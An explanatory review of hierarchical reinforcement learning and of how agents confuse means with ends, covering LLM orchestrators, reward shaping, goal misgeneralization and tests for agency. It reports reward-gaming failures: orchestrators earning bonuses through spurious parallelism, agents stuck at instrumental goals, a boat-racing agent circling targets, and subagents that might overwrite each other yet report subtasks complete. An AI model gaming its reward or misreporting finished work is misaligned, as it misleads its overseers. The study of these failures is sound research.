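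Ahilan and Dayan acknowledge that workers with different rewards won't in general cooperate fully, and that their design introduces some competition. They don't think this is always harmful. A manager might even set workers against each other deliberately, as designers do with generative adversarial networks, where one network produces fake data and another tries to detect it.

### Language models that direct other language models

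Some recent systems use a language model as an orchestrator, which divides a job among other language models called subagents. *Kimi K2.5* (Kimi Team, 2026), a technical report from Moonshot AI, explains how the company trained an orchestrator with reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, describes it as the only public industrial case in its collection that explicitly discloses such training, and reports that the system can run up to 100 subagents and 1,500 coordinated steps.

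Only the orchestrator learns during this training. The subagents are fixed copies of earlier versions of the model, so they receive no reward, and the orchestrator treats their answers as observations. Kimi Team chose this partly because it is hard to tell which level deserves credit for a result, since the final answer doesn't show how well each subagent did its part. Fixing the subagents also means that the orchestrator doesn't have to keep adjusting to changes in their behavior, as a manager does when its workers are still learning.

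The orchestrator's reward has three parts:

r = λ₁ × r_parallel + λ₂ × r_finish + r_perf

- r_perf measures how well the whole system solved the task.
- r_parallel rewards the orchestrator for starting subagents. Without it, training can settle on an orchestrator that does everything itself.
- r_finish rewards it for subtasks that the subagents complete.

The bonus for completed subtasks is meant to address a problem with the bonus for starting subagents. An orchestrator can earn the latter by starting many subagents without dividing the work usefully, which Kimi Team calls "spurious parallelism", because the bonus rewards starting subagents whether or not it helps solve the task. The bonus for completed subtasks could in principle have a similar fault, since an orchestrator could earn it by handing out trivially easy subtasks. Kimi Team reduces the weights of both bonuses, λ₁ and λ₂, to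 zero during training, so that by the end only the task result is rewarded.

The training also limits the number of steps, counted in a way that favours useful division of work. When several subagents run in parallel, only the steps of the longest-running one count. If the orchestrator takes one step to start three subagents that need 4, 6 and 10 steps, the total is 11. Splitting the longest job into two parallel jobs of 5 steps would cut the total to 7, but adding a fourth subagent without shortening the longest job would not reduce it.

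Kimi Team reports that the system was up to 4.5 times as fast as a single agent on tasks that involve searching many sources. Its F1 score, which combines the share of the right items that a system finds with the share of its findings that are right, rose from 72.8 to 79.0 per cent.

These results measure speed and accuracy, and the training reward counts completed subtasks, so none of these figures shows how often subagents interfere with one another's work. Subagents that only search rarely have a chance to interfere anyway, because reading one source doesn't undo the reading of another. Subagents that edit the same program could overwrite each other's changes and still report their subtasks as complete. Such overwriting would affect the orchestrator's reward only if it made the final result worse.

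Other systems train the subagent instead. *Adaptation of Agentic AI* (2025), a survey, describes QAgent, in which a subagent learns to search for documents while the language model that uses them stays fixed. In one stage of training, the subagent gets a reward only if the fixed model answers correctly using those documents, which is the opposite of reward hiding.

| System | What the higher level is rewarded for | What the lower level is rewarded for |
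|---|---|---|
| FMH, collision task | Covering the true targets | Approaching the assigned landmark and avoiding collisions |
| Kimi K2.5 | The task result, plus temporary bonuses for starting subagents and completing subtasks | Nothing, because the subagents don't learn at this stage |
| QAgent, stage described above | Nothing, because the main model doesn't learn | A correct answer from the main model |

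A QAgent subagent gets no reward for finding a document that looks relevant but doesn't help, but it can also miss out on a reward for good documents if the main model misreads them. Of the three, only FMH has several learning workers pursuing separate rewards at the same time, so only its workers could learn to compete.

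## Do agents without built-in levels keep means and ends apart?

A feudal agent keeps the rewards for the key and the chest separate. A flat agent has only one reward, so a designer who wants to encourage it to fetch keys has to add a bonus for them to the reward for chests. If the agent gets 1 for a key and 10 for a chest, it learns from a total of 11, which doesn't distinguish the reward for the means from the reward for the end.

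*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) shows that even a slight mixing of means and ends can ruin an agent's performance.

### Three states and a misplaced reward

Their example has three states. In each one the agent can choose to move or to stay.

| State | Task reward per step | Result of "move" | Result of "stay" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | Reaches the instrumental goal with probability ε, otherwise remains | Remains |
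| Instrumental goal | −1 | Reaches the terminal goal | Remains |
| Terminal goal | M | Returns to the common state | Returns to the common state |

The agent should earn as much reward per step as possible in the long run. Suppose, for illustration, that M is 100 and ε is 0.01. An agent that always moves spends 100 steps on average in the common state and one in each of the other two, so it earns 99 every 102 steps, or about 0.97 per step. In general, it earns ε(M − 1)/(1 + 2ε) per step.

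Suppose the designer raises the reward at the instrumental goal from −1 to 5, a twentieth of M, because the agent has to pass through it. Staying there earns 5 per step, while moving on earns 105 every 102 steps, or about 1.03 per step. An agent that maximises this reward therefore goes to the instrumental goal and never leaves. Its task reward is −1 per step, the lowest average any policy can get.

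A much smaller bonus would have had the same effect. With these numbers, the agent stays at the instrumental goal if the reward there is above 0.99, which is less than a hundredth of the reward at the terminal goal.

### How slight can the mixture be?

Marklund and colleagues describe a faulty reward as a mixture of the task reward r and the value V of each state:

faulty reward = (1 − β) × r + β × V

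The weight β measures how much the designer has confused the two. Value here means the reward that the best policy will collect from a state onwards, relative to its long-run average. If the common state has a value of 0, the instrumental goal has a value of 97.06, almost as high as the terminal goal's 99.03, although the instrumental goal's own reward is negative. Even a small β therefore raises its faulty reward considerably.

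| β | Faulty reward per step for staying at the instrumental goal | Faulty reward per step for always moving | Agent's choice | Task reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 0.97 | Move | 0.97 |
| 0.01 | −0.02 | 0.98 | Move | 0.97 |
| 0.03 | 1.94 | 1.00 | Stay | −1 |
| 1 | 97.06 | 1.92 | Stay | −1 |

The choice changes when β is about 0.02. Marklund and colleagues prove that however small β is, the agent will get stuck if M is large enough and ε is small enough. Their proof, in a longer version by Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), shows that ε below β/3 and M above 9/β² are always sufficient. When β is 0.1, this means ε below 0.033 and M above 900, though the table shows that less extreme values can be enough.

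Two features of the environment make a slight mixture of means and ends so harmful. First, the agent can't reach the terminal goal often. If ε were 1, it could return there every three steps, and the reward at the instrumental goal would have to exceed 50 before staying became the better policy. Second, the agent can stay at the instrumental goal and collect the reward there repeatedly. If it had to leave after one step, it would collect the bonus of 5 on its way to the terminal goal, and always moving would still be the best policy. For the same reason, a bonus for picking up a key is safer if the key then disappears.

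The theorem covers only this three-state example. Marklund and colleagues expect the problem to arise more widely, but they say their definition is probably too strict for real faulty rewards, which are unlikely to be an exact weighted average of reward and value.

### Learning a reward from human choices

A designer may also mix means and ends without adding a bonus, by learning the reward from people's choices. Marklund and colleagues give the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. An assistant that sees only her choice can't tell whether she likes vegetables or dislikes them but eats them for her health. In the second case, it should look for healthier ice cream instead of cooking more vegetables.

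In a common method of reward learning, people compare two short recordings of an agent's behaviour. The program then searches for a reward function that makes their choices as likely as possible, on the assumption that they add up the rewards within each recording. But they may also consider what is likely to happen after the recording ends.

Suppose both recordings start in the same state and last one step, with the first ending in state x and the second in state y. If people judge each recording by the reward at the start plus the value of the state where it ends, the reward at the start cancels out:

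probability of choosing the first = σ(V(x) − V(y))

The function σ turns a difference into a probability between 0 and 1. The program models the same choices using the difference between its learned rewards for x and y, so it fits them best when the learned rewards differ by as much as the values. Marklund and colleagues prove that with unlimited data, and comparisons that link all the states, the learned reward equals the value plus a constant, which is the case of β = 1. In the three-state example with ε = 0.01, the agent then gets stuck whenever M is above about 1.01. Longer recordings contain more of the actual reward, so the program learns a mixture of reward and value.

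The closest thing to evidence from a trained agent comes from a 2018 study by Borja Ibarz and colleagues, in which agents played Atari games using learned rewards. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent climbed the ladder on the way to the key and stayed on the top rung. A video of the experiment shows the learned reward rising as the agent climbs. Marklund and colleagues take this as a sign that the reward function had absorbed the value of being near the key. The game also has both features described above, since completing the level ends the game and the agent can stay on the rung indefinitely. But the study wasn't a controlled test of this explanation.

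FuN's manager used similar waypoints in this game. Reaching a waypoint added nothing to the manager's own reward, so it could then direct the worker somewhere else.

Hand-written bonuses have caused similar failures. Marklund and colleagues cite a boat-racing agent that received rewards for hitting targets along the course. It learned to circle through the same targets without finishing a lap.

### A bonus that cancels out

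A designer can reward useful steps in a flat agent without changing which policy is best. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, call the method potential-based shaping. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds a bonus to the task reward for each step from s to s′:

bonus = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent gains reward for moving to a state with a higher potential and loses reward for moving back.

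Suppose place A has a potential of 0, place B has a potential of 10, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Moving from A to B gives a reward of 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9, and moving back gives −10. Staying at A gives 0, and staying at B gives 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1 per step.

| What the agent does, starting from A | Discounted bonuses | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at A | 0 + 0 + 0 + … | 0 |
| Goes to B and stays there | 9 − 0.9 − 0.81 − … | 0 |
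| Goes back and forth | 9 − 9 + 7.29 − 7.29 + … | 0 |

If the agent instead received 9 for each arrival at B and lost nothing by leaving, it would earn about 47 by going back and forth.

The totals are equal because each potential appears twice in the sum, once with a plus sign on arrival and once with a minus sign on departure. Only the potential of the starting state has no partner:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

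Every policy's return from s₀ therefore changes by the same amount, −Φ(s₀), and a policy that was best without the bonuses is still best with them. If the task can end, the final state must have a potential of 0 for the change to equal −Φ(s₀). Srivastava and Jerath rely on the same cancellation when they reward their manager for changes in a predictability score.

In lecture slides on the paper, Klassen (2016) illustrates the difference with a bicycle that loses 1 point for each move and earns 100 for reaching a goal. If the designer adds 3 points for each move towards the goal, a move forward and a move back together earn 2 − 1 = 1. The bicycle can earn more by repeating this forever than by finishing. With potentials that rise by 3 with each position towards the goal, moving back also loses an extra 3 points. The two moves together earn 2 − 4 = −2, the same as without the bonus.

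The method also works for the three-state example. If the designer uses the values as potentials, without discounting, the bonuses are 97.06 for reaching the instrumental goal, 1.97 for moving on to the terminal goal and −99.03 for returning to the common state. The bonuses add up to 0 over a full cycle, and staying at the instrumental goal earns none, so the agent has no reason to stay there. The same values trapped the agent when it received them as rewards for being in a state.

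The potentials don't have to be correct. Any function of the state preserves the best policy, although some help the agent learn faster than others. Learning is easiest when the potentials equal the true values, much as exit values give a MAXQ worker the worth of each exit. In one of the paper's tests, described by Klassen, an agent had to pick up four numbered flags in order and then reach a goal. Each flag raised the potential by a fifth of the estimated number of steps needed to reach the goal directly, or by 4 if the estimate was 20. The flags were rewarded subgoals in a flat agent, and the rewards didn't change the best policy.

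*Policy invariance under reward transformations* also shows that a general guarantee requires this form of bonus. Any other change to the reward, apart from multiplying it by a positive number or adding a constant, can lead the agent to a worse policy in some environments. A designer who knows more about the environment may have other safe choices. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends the result by describing all the changes that preserve the best policies in a given task.

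The guarantee covers which policies are best, and an agent that hasn't finished learning may follow a different one. It also holds only if the bonuses have exactly the right form. Marklund and colleagues describe a 2024 study in which Brad Knox and colleagues examined rewards based on each action's advantage, the amount by which its value exceeds the value of the state. Such rewards preserve the best policy, since an action's advantage is its expected reward after shaping with the true values as potentials. But agents did poorly when the learned rewards only approximated the advantage. A guessed potential still preserves the best policy because its bonuses cancel, whereas errors in a directly learned advantage may not.

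### The agent that collected too many keys

A flat agent rewarded only for the task may still treat useful steps as ends. Langosco, Koch and colleagues demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), an early set of experiments in which agents stayed competent in a new environment but pursued something other than the reward they were trained on.

In one experiment, an agent moved through randomly generated mazes containing keys and chests. It picked up any key it came across, and each chest it opened used up one key. Only opening a chest earned a reward. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, and the test mazes had twice as many keys as chests.

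With five keys and ten chests, for example, every key opens a chest, so an agent loses little by always going for keys. With ten keys and five chests, half the keys are useless. The trained agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, which delayed its reward. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of its collected keys in the corner of the screen, with chests still unopened.

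Langosco and colleagues say the agent learned to collect as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. They suggest that this was easier to learn because keys gave the agent more frequent feedback than chests. A spare key would have had no value in a table of correct values, but the agent used a neural network, which had to generalize to situations it hadn't seen. Langosco and colleagues give no success rates in their main account of the experiment. They also accept that other learned goals might explain the behaviour in their experiments, and say their work doesn't show that the agents search for ways to reach a goal of their own.

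In another of their experiments, two parts of an agent learned different goals. The agent was trained on a platform game in which a coin always lay next to a wall at the right-hand end. One part of its network chose actions, and another, the critic, estimated values used to train the first. When the researchers made the wall passable, the critic gave the highest values to positions just in front of it, but the agent went through the wall all 114 times it got there. Neither part had learned to value the coin itself, although both had been trained on the reward for reaching it. Placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

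*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) makes the ambiguity in the key mazes more precise by comparing the true goal of collecting chests with a proxy goal that also rewards keys. Both goals lead to much the same behavior in most mazes with 3 keys and 10 chests, but the proxy goal leads to long detours for keys in most mazes with 10 keys and 3 chests. An agent trained only in the first kind of maze therefore gets little evidence about which goal it should learn.

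A hierarchical agent might make the same mistake, though none of these experiments tested one. A manager trained where keys were scarce could keep giving the worker the subgoal of fetching them when keys were plentiful. A researcher could at least see the subgoals the manager set.

### Do levels form by themselves?

An agent without built-in levels can still develop something like subgoals inside its network. Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues looked for them in networks trained to predict another agent's next action (*Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, 2025).

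The agents in the recordings had to visit coloured squares in a given order. Some moved on a 7-by-7 grid, and others controlled the joints of a simulated four-legged robot. Reaching each square was a subgoal, but the recordings contained only observations and actions, with no rewards or subgoal labels. The network was therefore trained to imitate behaviour, not to maximise reward.

The researchers first tested whether a simple classifier could identify the current subgoal from the network's activations, the numbers that pass from one layer to the next. On the grid tasks, which were built from four subgoals, the classifier's accuracy rose from about 30 per cent in the early layers to about 50 per cent halfway through the network. It also assigned more probability to the correct subgoal as the network saw more of the agent's behaviour.

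Being able to read a subgoal from the activations doesn't show that the network uses it. The researchers therefore trained a small controller for each subgoal, which changed the activations in the middle of the network:

new activations = activations + U × activations

U is a matrix of learned numbers. The researchers got the network to complete longer tasks with new combinations of subgoals by switching on these controllers in the right order, without retraining the network itself. At this stage, they still had to provide the subgoal labels.

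#### From imitation to a working hierarchy

They then added a metacontroller, a second network that learned to produce controllers and to decide when to switch between them. It learned from the same kind of recordings, again without subgoal labels, by improving the first network's predictions. It switched controllers almost exactly when the subgoal changed. In the robot tasks, the researchers also took the code for "go to blue" from one situation and used it in another. Switching it on partway through a run raised the robot's success rate at reaching the blue square from 23 to 36 per cent, so the code affected the robot's behaviour but was far from controlling it completely.

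In the last stage, a new policy learned which controllers to use, through a method called internal RL. It received a single reward, and only if it completed the whole task. On the grid, it had to visit 12 squares in order, while the longest tasks in the recordings had only six. Ordinary reinforcement learning failed because choosing one action at a time succeeded only about once in a million attempts. Internal RL achieved a high success rate, while none of the methods it was compared with learned the tasks within a million episodes.

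No part of this system receives a reward for reaching a subgoal. The first network learns to predict, the metacontroller learns to improve those predictions, and the final policy learns from the task reward. This makes it similar to option-critic, except that here the patterns of behaviour come from imitation.

But the levels didn't appear entirely by themselves. The researchers built the tasks out of subgoals, and they designed the metacontroller to hold one controller for a while and then switch. The robot whose behaviour the network imitated had also received an extra reward for moving in the right direction. Only the first network's representation of the subgoals formed without instruction, and it had to form before the metacontroller was added. When the researchers trained both networks together, the metacontroller usually switched only once, at the start, and internal RL almost never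 succeeded.

Kobayashi and colleagues warn that their experiments were small and controlled. They also cite earlier studies which found that networks trained by ordinary reinforcement learning to play Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, had developed planning routines lasting several steps. A network trained on a flat reward may therefore still develop internal subgoals.

### Where the subgoal's reward is recorded

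These agents differ in how easily a researcher can find out that a step was meant as a means.

| Agent | What rewards the useful step | Where its role as a means is recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Feudal worker | A separate subgoal reward | In the manager's order and the worker's reward |
| Option-critic | Only the task reward that follows | Nowhere explicit, though the options are visible |
| Flat agent with a hand-written bonus | Part of a single total | In the designer's code, but not in the total the agent learns from |
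| Flat agent with potential-based shaping | A bonus that cancels out | In the potentials |
| Flat agent with a reward learned from human choices | The learned reward | Possibly nowhere |
| Key-collecting agent | Only the task reward that follows | Nowhere |
| Internal RL | Only the task reward that follows | In activations that researchers have to interpret |

Separate records make some mistakes easier to trace. If a feudal agent keeps fetching useless keys, a researcher can check whether the manager is still ordering them or the worker is fetching them without orders. If a flat agent with a learned reward stays on the ladder, the researcher can't tell from the high reward for the top rung whether people liked seeing the agent there or expected it to get the key next. The researcher would need other evidence, such as whether people still preferred recordings that ended on the rung once they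 knew the key was gone.

But the record only covers what the designers rewarded. The designers of the key-collecting agent knew they had rewarded it only for opening chests, but they had to test it in mazes with more keys than most agents would have had a use for to discover that it pursued keys. In most modern systems, a worker in a hierarchy also learns through a neural network, so it too could learn to pursue something that merely accompanied its subgoal during training.

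## Is a worker's subgoal a terminal goal or only a delegated means?

A feudal worker earns its reward for fetching the key, but the manager ordered the key only to open a chest. The usual definition of a terminal goal, something pursued for its own sake, doesn't settle which of these facts matters, because the phrase combines at least four ideas. Each one gives a test:

- Justification: the holder needs no further reason for the goal.
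- Persistence: the holder keeps pursuing the goal when it no longer serves anything else.
- Revocation: no other part of the system can withdraw the goal.
- Weighing: the holder weighs the goal against its other ends and doesn't derive it from them.

The four tests usually give the same result for people. Someone who loves music needs no reason to listen to it, listens even when it brings no other benefit, doesn't stop loving it on command, and balances it against time with friends. The tests can give different results for a hierarchical agent.

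### Three cases

A worker under reward hiding passes the justification test, because the chest doesn't affect the reward it learns from. It also passes the persistence test. It would still go after a key that opens nothing, because it still earns a reward of 1 for the key. *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* points out that people, by contrast, don't usually drive to the supermarket for chocolate if they know the chocolate is gone.

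The key fails the revocation test because the manager can replace it with another subgoal, though the manager sometimes has to wait for the current option to end. The weighing test has no clear answer, because the worker has only one reward and so has nothing to weigh the key against, and the manager, not the worker, derives the key from the chest.

An option-critic option can learn to stop at a doorway. Stopping there is worthwhile only because of the task return that follows, so the doorway fails the justification and weighing tests. The doorway also fails the revocation test, because the manager can stop choosing the option. Persistence depends on timing, because if the doorway stops being useful, the option keeps stopping there until further training eventually changes the stopping rule.

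For the agent as a whole, the task reward passes the justification and persistence tests, and no part of the agent can revoke it. If the reward has several parts, it also passes the weighing test. In Dietterich's taxi problem, for example, the agent weighs the reward for a delivery against the penalty for each action and derives neither from the other.

| Test | Worker under reward hiding: the key | Option-critic option: the doorway | Whole agent: the task reward |
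|---|---|---|---|
| Justification | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Persistence | Pass | Fail, once training has caught up | Pass |
| Revocation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Weighing | Unclear | Fail | Pass, if the reward has several parts |

The doorway is therefore a means and the task reward is an end, but the key is somewhere in between.

The whole agent's goal looks terminal only if we ignore its designers. A company might build a delivery robot because customers pay for parcel delivery. If they stop paying, the robot will keep delivering until the company retrains it. The robot is like the worker in that it pursues its reward without needing the company's reasons, and the company can change that reward.

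### Does the worker pursue the key or obedience?

So far, we have applied the tests as if the key were the worker's goal. But the same worker goes to the door when the manager orders it to, so its goal could also be to follow whatever order it has. The key would then be a means of obeying, and the manager could change what the worker must do to obey, but not its goal of obeying.

Whether a subgoal is better described as a terminal goal or a delegated means depends on how the program calculates the worker's return. If the return covers only the current subgoal, the worker gains nothing from being given a different one, and "fetch the key" adequately describes what it learns. If the return includes reward from later subgoals, as in FuN, the worker may abandon a distant key to get an easier subgoal. It is then treating the key as a means, and its behaviour fits the goal of collecting subgoal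 reward, which remains even if the key subgoal is withdrawn.

### Bridle-makers and clerks

Aristotle, in *Nicomachean Ethics*, ranks skilled occupations by what they serve. Bridle-making serves riding, and riding serves strategy, which aims at victory. The ends of the higher occupation are preferable because people pursue the lower ones for their sake. This ranking is the same whether an end is an activity or a product, so a direction set by FuN's manager would rank the same as a target state set by Director's manager.

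Bridle-making would still rank below riding even if the bridle-maker loved well-made bridles and would go on making them if nobody rode. Such a person would pass the justification and persistence tests, but the ranking doesn't depend on the maker's attitude. By this standard, the worker's key is a means, because the agent as a whole fetches keys to open chests.

Aristotle adds that the chain must end, because if people chose everything for the sake of something else, their desire would be "empty and vain". He places politics at the top because it determines which sciences a state should study, who should learn them and how far. A manager similarly chooses which subtask to run and for how long.

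A designer can use Aristotle's ranking to decide which goal should give way when two conflict, but not to predict which one will. Riders can refuse to buy a bad bridle, which gives the bridle-maker a reason to care about riding. A worker under reward hiding has no such reason to care about the chest, because it is rewarded only for reaching its subgoal.

In bureaucracies, a means can turn into an end, which sociologists call the displacement of goals. An office introduces a rule for a purpose, and its clerks come to value following the rule for its own sake, whatever the situation. The office then becomes slow to adapt.

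The useless key resembles this case but arose differently. The clerks came to treat a means as an end through long practice, while the worker was rewarded for the key itself from the start. The worker is more like a clerk who is paid per completed form and has never learned what the forms are for. The key-collecting agent that Langosco and colleagues trained is closer to the original clerks, because it was rewarded only for opening chests but came to pursue keys. More varied training might have prevented that agent's mistake, but the feudal worker will keep fetching useless keys until the designer changes its reward or the manager stops ordering them.

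### Does a means protect the rest of the plan?

Another way to tell a means from an end is to look at what its holder avoids damaging. Someone who goes to buy paint for a fence won't drive through the fence to get to the shop sooner. If buying paint were their terminal goal, the state of the fence wouldn't matter to them. Some writers on AI safety argue that every instrumental goal comes with an implicit requirement not to wreck the rest of the plan. When several people work on one project, this requirement extends to leaving shared tools usable and telling the others where the tools are.

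Under reward hiding, a worker's reward includes no such demand. Suppose the worker can reach the key in two steps by crossing a weak floor, which then collapses and permanently cuts off the chest. A safe route to the key takes four steps, and the chest can then be reached in four more. The worker receives a reward of 1 for the key, the manager receives 10 for the chest, and the discount factor is 0.9.

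| What the worker learns from | Short route | Safe route | Worker's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The key only | 0.9² = 0.81 | 0.9⁴ = 0.66 | Short |
| The key, plus the task value of the state where it stops | 0.9² × (1 + 0) = 0.81 | 0.9⁴ × (1 + 6.56) = 4.96 | Safe |

In the first case, the worker cuts off access to the chest to get the key sooner. The manager then learns that ordering the key is worth nothing, although the order would have been worth 0.9⁸ × 10, or about 4.3, with a worker that kept the chest reachable. By this standard, the key is a terminal goal for the worker.

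In the second case, the worker's return includes the value of the state where it stops, as with exit values or a reward-respecting subtask, so the worker is rewarded for protecting the rest of the plan. A MAXQ worker with the same subgoal reward at every exit is an intermediate case. It would avoid the weak floor if the collapse caused an immediate penalty, but not if the only harm was losing access to the chest.

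Those who make this argument think respect for the rest of the plan needs no special design, because it follows from the reason for adopting a means. This is plausible for a single planner that knows the whole plan. But Dayan and Hinton's information hiding deliberately keeps that knowledge from the worker, so the designer of a feudal hierarchy has to build this respect into the worker's reward. Ahilan and Dayan did this by penalising workers for colliding with one another.

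### Should we drop the distinction?

Some critics think the distinction between terminal and instrumental goals is confused, and compare goals to genes. A plant's genes for chlorophyll last only because so many other genes depend on them, and evolution would replace them if it could do so without breaking the rest. A biologist could still predict fairly well how the other genes change by assuming that evolution preserves the chlorophyll genes for their own sake. On this view, goals differ in how hard they are to replace and in which other goals they control, and none is terminal in any deeper sense.

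A related comparison treats subgoals as employees. An organisation hires people to help and usually dismisses them when they no longer do, but some become hard to dismiss and begin to influence what the organisation does. Something similar happens when a manager keeps setting a subgoal that the worker has already mastered, even though one it hasn't mastered would be better. The worker's existing skill then influences which subgoals the manager sets.

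The strongest reply is that wanting something as a means depends on believing it will help. Someone who carries an umbrella because rain is forecast will leave it at home if the forecast changes, but someone who simply likes carrying one will take it anyway. In a feudal agent, the manager's value estimate for the key corresponds to the belief, because evidence about the chest can change it. That evidence doesn't change the worker's reward. A goal can be hard to replace and still be a means, as the key would be for a manager that updated its estimate very slowly.

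#### Degrees of supervision

Another proposal is to consider how closely the rest of the system supervises each part, which makes the revocation test a matter of degree. A closely supervised part can do only what other parts allow, and they can change it or shut it down. FuN's worker is closely supervised because its manager sets a new subgoal at every step, while an option under call-and-return has more freedom until it stops.

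But knowing that a worker is supervised isn't enough to predict what it will do when nobody intervenes. SOL's health option has the same reward whether the manager runs it for two steps or for 64. The option learns what to do from that reward, while the manager chooses how long it runs, so a designer needs to know both to predict how much harm the option could cause.

Supporters of this view also suggest choosing parts whose own aims already favour cooperation, instead of supervising them closely. Option-critic's options come close to this, because they learn from the task return. Supporters also suspect that close supervision makes parts less capable. The experiments on interruption offer mixed support for this, because agents often learn faster when they commit to longer options but can end up with worse results.

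#### Two meanings of "goal"

The word "goal" can mean a success metric, the quantity that learning is meant to increase, or a target state, a state that the learned behaviour leads to. An agent usually acquires its target states by learning to do well on its success metric.

| Learner | Success metric | Target state |
|---|---|---|
| Manager | Task reward | The key, then the open chest |
| Worker under reward hiding | Subgoal reward | The key |
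| Option-critic option | Task return | The doorway |
| Key-collecting agent | Reward for opening chests | Keys |

When a manager delegates, its target state becomes part of the worker's success metric. In Director, for example, the state the manager chooses appears in the formula for the worker's reward.

On this view, terminal and instrumental goals are both kinds of target state, and only a system that plans with ends and means has them. A simple worker reacts to the current state and the current order and doesn't represent the key as being for anything, so the key would be neither a terminal nor an instrumental goal for it. The view fits simple workers well. The designer can still use the success metric to predict that the worker will keep fetching useless keys.

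### Is the worker an agent at all?

All of this assumes that the worker can have goals. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a causal test for agency. Roughly, an agent is a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. A rock that is the right size to block a pipe isn't an agent, because its size wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

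The main example is a mouse on the middle of three icy squares. The mouse chooses left or right and slips in the opposite direction a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The mouse finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7 if it chooses right, and 0.3 if it chooses left. The mouse counts as an agent because it would choose left instead if it learned that the cheese was now usually on the left, or that it now slipped three times out of four.

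A variation of the test identifies what the agent values for its own sake. The experimenter removes the further effects of a variable, such as the mouse's position, and checks whether the agent still adapts to changes in what determines it. DeepMind (2022) explains in its summary of the work that the mouse stops adapting to the ice once its position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese. Its position was therefore only a means to getting the cheese. The cheese has no further effects in this model, so it counts as something the mouse values for its own sake.

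#### The same key, tested twice

A researcher could change a hierarchical agent's environment so that having the key no longer affected whether the chest opened, then change how hard the key is to reach and retrain each level while holding the other fixed. Retraining would give the manager no incentive to adapt its orders, because the key would no longer lead to any task reward. The worker would still learn the new way to the key, because its own reward would be unchanged. The key would therefore be a means for the manager and an end for the worker.

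The result for the worker depends on which variables the researcher includes. If the subgoal reward is a separate variable and the researcher also disconnects the key from it, the worker will stop adapting too, so the reward counts as the end and the key as a means to it. Kenton and colleagues accept this kind of dependence. If a model leaves out the variable an agent values, their method labels whatever directly affects that variable as the end.

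#### Actors and critics

Kenton and colleagues also analyse a system with two learning parts. A critic predicts the reward for each possible action, and an actor uses those predictions to choose an action. The actor's score is the critic's prediction for the chosen action, and the critic's score is minus the squared difference between that prediction and the actual reward.

Suppose the critic predicts 5 for left and 8 for right. The actor goes right and scores 8, whatever happens next. If the actual reward is 6, the critic scores −(6 − 8)² = −4. If the consequences of going right change, the critic can score higher by revising its predictions, but the actor changes its choice only after the critic has revised them. Similarly, the chest affects a feudal worker's choices only through the manager's orders, but the worker responds directly to changes in how its actions lead to the key.

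The method finds two agents with different goals in this system. Paul Christiano had pointed out that one could also model the actor as a simple mechanism and the critic as the only agent. Kenton and colleagues say this would wrongly imply that the system isn't trying to influence the reward. But they accept a less detailed model in which the actor and critic form a single agent that pursues the reward.

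The same applies to a manager and worker. A detailed model treats them as two agents, with the key as an end for the worker, while a coarser model treats them as one agent, for which the key is a means. In an online discussion of *Discovering Agents*, one of the researchers says that simplifying a model can change how many agents it contains. They expect that it won't change whether there are any, but they don't yet have results to confirm this.

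#### When levels share a reward

The method groups parts into a single agent if the same valued variable links them. Kenton and colleagues describe a human and a robot that share one utility, which the method wrongly groups as a single agent, a flaw they hope to correct. In option-critic, the manager and the options all learn from the task return, so the method would also treat them as one agent. That seems right here, because the options have no separate ends. A worker under full reward hiding shares no reward with its manager, so it would count as a separate agent.

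FuN's worker learns from both the task reward and a reward for following its subgoal. The method would group the worker with the manager if the task reward affects the worker's choices at all, even if the worker often gives up task reward to follow its subgoal more closely. The grouping therefore doesn't measure how far the aims of two levels differ.

The method can also fail to identify an agent whose choices affect its own reward only because another agent adapts to its policy, as in one of the paper's examples. A worker might influence its own later reward in a similar way, because the manager may learn to set subgoals that the worker is good at reaching.

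#### After training stops

Most trained policies stop learning once they are in use, so Kenton and colleagues count the training process as an agent but generally not the policy it produces. They compare such a policy to a thermostat. If someone changed the heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would still switch it on when the room was cold, although the thermostat's designers would have built it differently if they had known. Likewise, if someone reversed a trained worker's controls, the worker would walk away from the key.

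By this standard, neither a frozen worker nor a frozen manager is an agent in its own right. In the online discussion, the researchers say that such systems inherit their agency from the process that made them, and reserve "proper agents" for systems that can adapt by themselves, as people do. The end that the key serves would then belong to the worker's training process.

In the same discussion, a reader objects that the definition mainly shows how hard it is to identify agents, because someone first has to decide what counts as a policy. One of the researchers agrees that the method depends on how the variables are divided, and points to an appendix of the paper that derives a natural division for repeated games. The division is easier still in a small simulated hierarchy, because the designers have already specified each level's policy and reward.
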